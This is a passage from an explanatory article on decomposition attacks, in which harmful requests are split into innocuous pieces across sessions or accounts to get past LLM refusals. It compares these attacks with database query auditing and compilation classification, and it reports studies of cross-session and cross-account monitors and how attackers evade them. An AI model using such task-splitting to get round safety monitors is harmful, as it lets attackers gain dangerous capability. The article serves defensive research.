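A provider would struggle to apply the bound, because it requires assumptions about what every adversary already believes, and k has no upper limit if people can keep opening accounts. The measure is more practical for testing. In one experiment, a small model asked a larger, filtered model harmless-looking questions and combined the answers. With Mistral 7B asking the questions, average leakage on a set of biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a method that tried to force a direct answer. On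 chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Databases that check each question against the last

Statistical databases have the same problem, since they answer questions about groups but must not expose individuals. In query auditing, a program called an auditor checks each new question together with all the earlier ones. An online auditor can refuse to answer a question. An offline auditor looks for disclosures after the answers have gone out, as Shmatikov explains in the university lecture *Query Auditing*.

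Suppose a company's database may reveal total bonuses but nobody's individual bonus, and someone asks for three totals:

1. Ben and Carla received $7,000 together.
2. Carla and Dev received $9,000 together.
3. Ben and Dev received $8,000 together.

After the first two answers, Carla's bonus could still be anything from nothing to $7,000, but the third answer reveals everyone's bonus. The three totals add up to $24,000 and count everyone twice, so the bonuses total $12,000. Subtracting each pair's total from that shows that Dev got $5,000, Ben $3,000 and Carla $4,000. The auditor therefore has to refuse the third question, even though it would have been safe to answer first.

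This refusal reveals nothing, because any answer to the third question would have exposed the bonuses, so the questioner could have predicted the refusal. Other refusals leak information. Suppose the auditor refuses only when the true answer would expose someone, and the first question asks for the total of all three bonuses. The auditor can safely answer "$12,000". If the total were zero, the answer would show that nobody received a bonus, so the auditor would refuse. But the auditor refuses this question only when the total is zero, so the refusal also shows that nobody received a bonus.

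Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed auditors that decide whether to refuse using only what the questioner already knows, namely the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The questioner could work out the decision in advance, so a refusal reveals nothing new. But such an auditor must refuse more often. It has to withhold the total of the three bonuses even when that total is $12,000, because the total could have been zero. Later work, such as *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), also protects against leaks from refusals when questions mix sums, maximums and other statistics.

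A chatbot's refusals can leak information in the same way. If Anna's chatbot tells her that the present isn't a scooter or a kite but refuses to say whether it is a bicycle, she can infer that it is.

Auditing a chatbot is much harder than auditing sums, though. An auditor can calculate exactly what a set of totals implies, but no comparable calculation exists for paragraphs of text. A chatbot's users can also find missing pieces elsewhere. Even a database auditor fails if two people ask separately and then share their answers, unless it treats their questions as one series.

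### Unclassified pieces of a secret

US secrecy rules address the problem from the document holder's side. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. The order also tells officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to.

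*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a handbook chapter based on a 1992 article, argues against classifying mere collections of public facts, because an adversary can collect the same facts. The chapter relies on what classification specialists call the keystone principle, that if the whole is secret, at least one of the pieces must be too. It makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something, such as a judgment about which facts matter.

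The chapter also describes the problem of where to draw the line. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified, it is unclear how to treat a list of 23 or 499.

One argument in the chapter is that unclassified items do no damage individually, so any number of them together does none either. This can fail, as with the bonuses, where the third total is harmless only to someone who lacks the first two. The keystone principle avoids the problem by protecting one piece in advance.

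For a chatbot, that would mean refusing one essential piece to everybody. Anna's chatbot could refuse all questions about wheels, which would leave her with two possible presents without inconveniencing anyone else. The principle is less helpful with a phishing kit, because login pages and password-reset emails are ordinary products, and refusing to write them would hinder many web developers.

### Following one account

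Providers already investigate misuse across conversations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets, and that outside software had divided the operation into tasks that looked innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. OpenAI's wider monitoring of high-risk accounts, mentioned earlier, also looks beyond the latest request. Such reports describe the cases that companies found, so they can't show what share they missed.

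Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether an account's history helps. They divided questions that leading models refuse, and related questions that the models answer, into pieces. They then measured how well classifiers could tell pieces of the refused questions from pieces of the answered ones. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Training it on examples of the same kind raised its AUC to 0.76.

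The researchers then kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each account and had a language model judge the user from them. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history is more useful to a model that can reason about it. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones prevents harmless requests from displacing the evidence. Large numbers of harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably.

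Isak and Dressman propose keeping a checklist instead of the requests. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and after every session the system marks any component the session produced. It flags the account once the marks cover a chosen share of any list. This extends the hospital's two yes-or-no entries to a whole account. Harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence because they never remove a mark.

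Permanent marks also build up for innocent people. Suppose that in each session, a web developer has a 1% chance of producing each of four listed components. After 200 sessions, the chance of having produced any particular one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the components are independent, the chance of having produced all four is about 56%. Letting marks expire would protect the developer, but it would also protect an attacker who is willing to wait.

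### Comparing many accounts

An account's history is little use against someone who opens a new account for each piece. The monitor in Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper therefore groups related requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and either adds the request to the most similar group or starts a new one. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

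The researchers hid cyberattacks split across conversations in simulated traffic and compared this system with an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
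| 10 | Grouped accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for around 99% of requests. But its advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, and a real service may have thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one. With false-positive rates this high, the system, like the sequential monitors, is better for choosing cases to review more closely than for stopping people automatically.

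Six testers with full knowledge of the system then spent two months trying to defeat it. The system also caught some ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because testers reused variants of the same attempt under different accounts. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard to disguise an attack can still get through.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to which requests belong together. A question about wheels and a question about batteries seem unrelated unless you know that both are about Anna's present. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) therefore proposes retrieving earlier requests that seem to serve the same goal, even if their subjects differ. It presents the method as an aid to monitoring and triage, not a complete defence.

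### Privacy, legitimate research and unwatched models

All these systems require the provider to keep information about past conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems, and notes that measuring how common such attacks are would also require private logs. A longer history helps to catch slower attackers but exposes more of everyone's conversations if the records leak. A checklist stores much less than full transcripts, but a user who disputes a mark on it may have no transcript to point to. When accounts are grouped, a person's request can come under suspicion partly because of what strangers have asked.

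Researchers with legitimate questions may suffer most. Someone who studies phishing might ask for every component of a phishing kit over several months. If an attacker's history contains the same requests, no classifier can tell the two people apart from the text alone, just as none can tell two answers apart from a prefix they share. The provider needs other information, such as a verified employer, before it gives the researcher wider access. Glukhov and colleagues recommended this kind of access control in 2023, but it favours people at recognised institutions over independent researchers and anyone who needs to remain anonymous.

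Attackers can run open models on their own computers, where no provider is watching, but 2025 experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that monitoring can still matter. On 50 difficult biology questions, chosen partly because weak models got them wrong, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as random guessing. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a version of Qwen trained to divide questions sent the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right. The knowledge Qwen lacked came from a model that a provider could monitor. As open models improve, attackers will need less from monitored ones, and monitoring will cover a smaller part of the work.

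Defenders can also reply that dividing a task takes knowledge and effort, and that mistakes accumulate. Brown and colleagues found that when a model was willing to answer a question directly, dividing the question gave worse results than simply asking it. Some of Isak and Dressman's runs failed because an early step went wrong and later sessions lacked what they needed.

But software can now do much of this planning. In 2026 experiments by Brown and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security tasks by itself, but solved 36.7–40% of them when it divided the work among GPT-5.2 agents that never received the whole task. Having to divide a task may still deter someone working by hand, but it is a much weaker obstacle for anyone who can run a capable open model.
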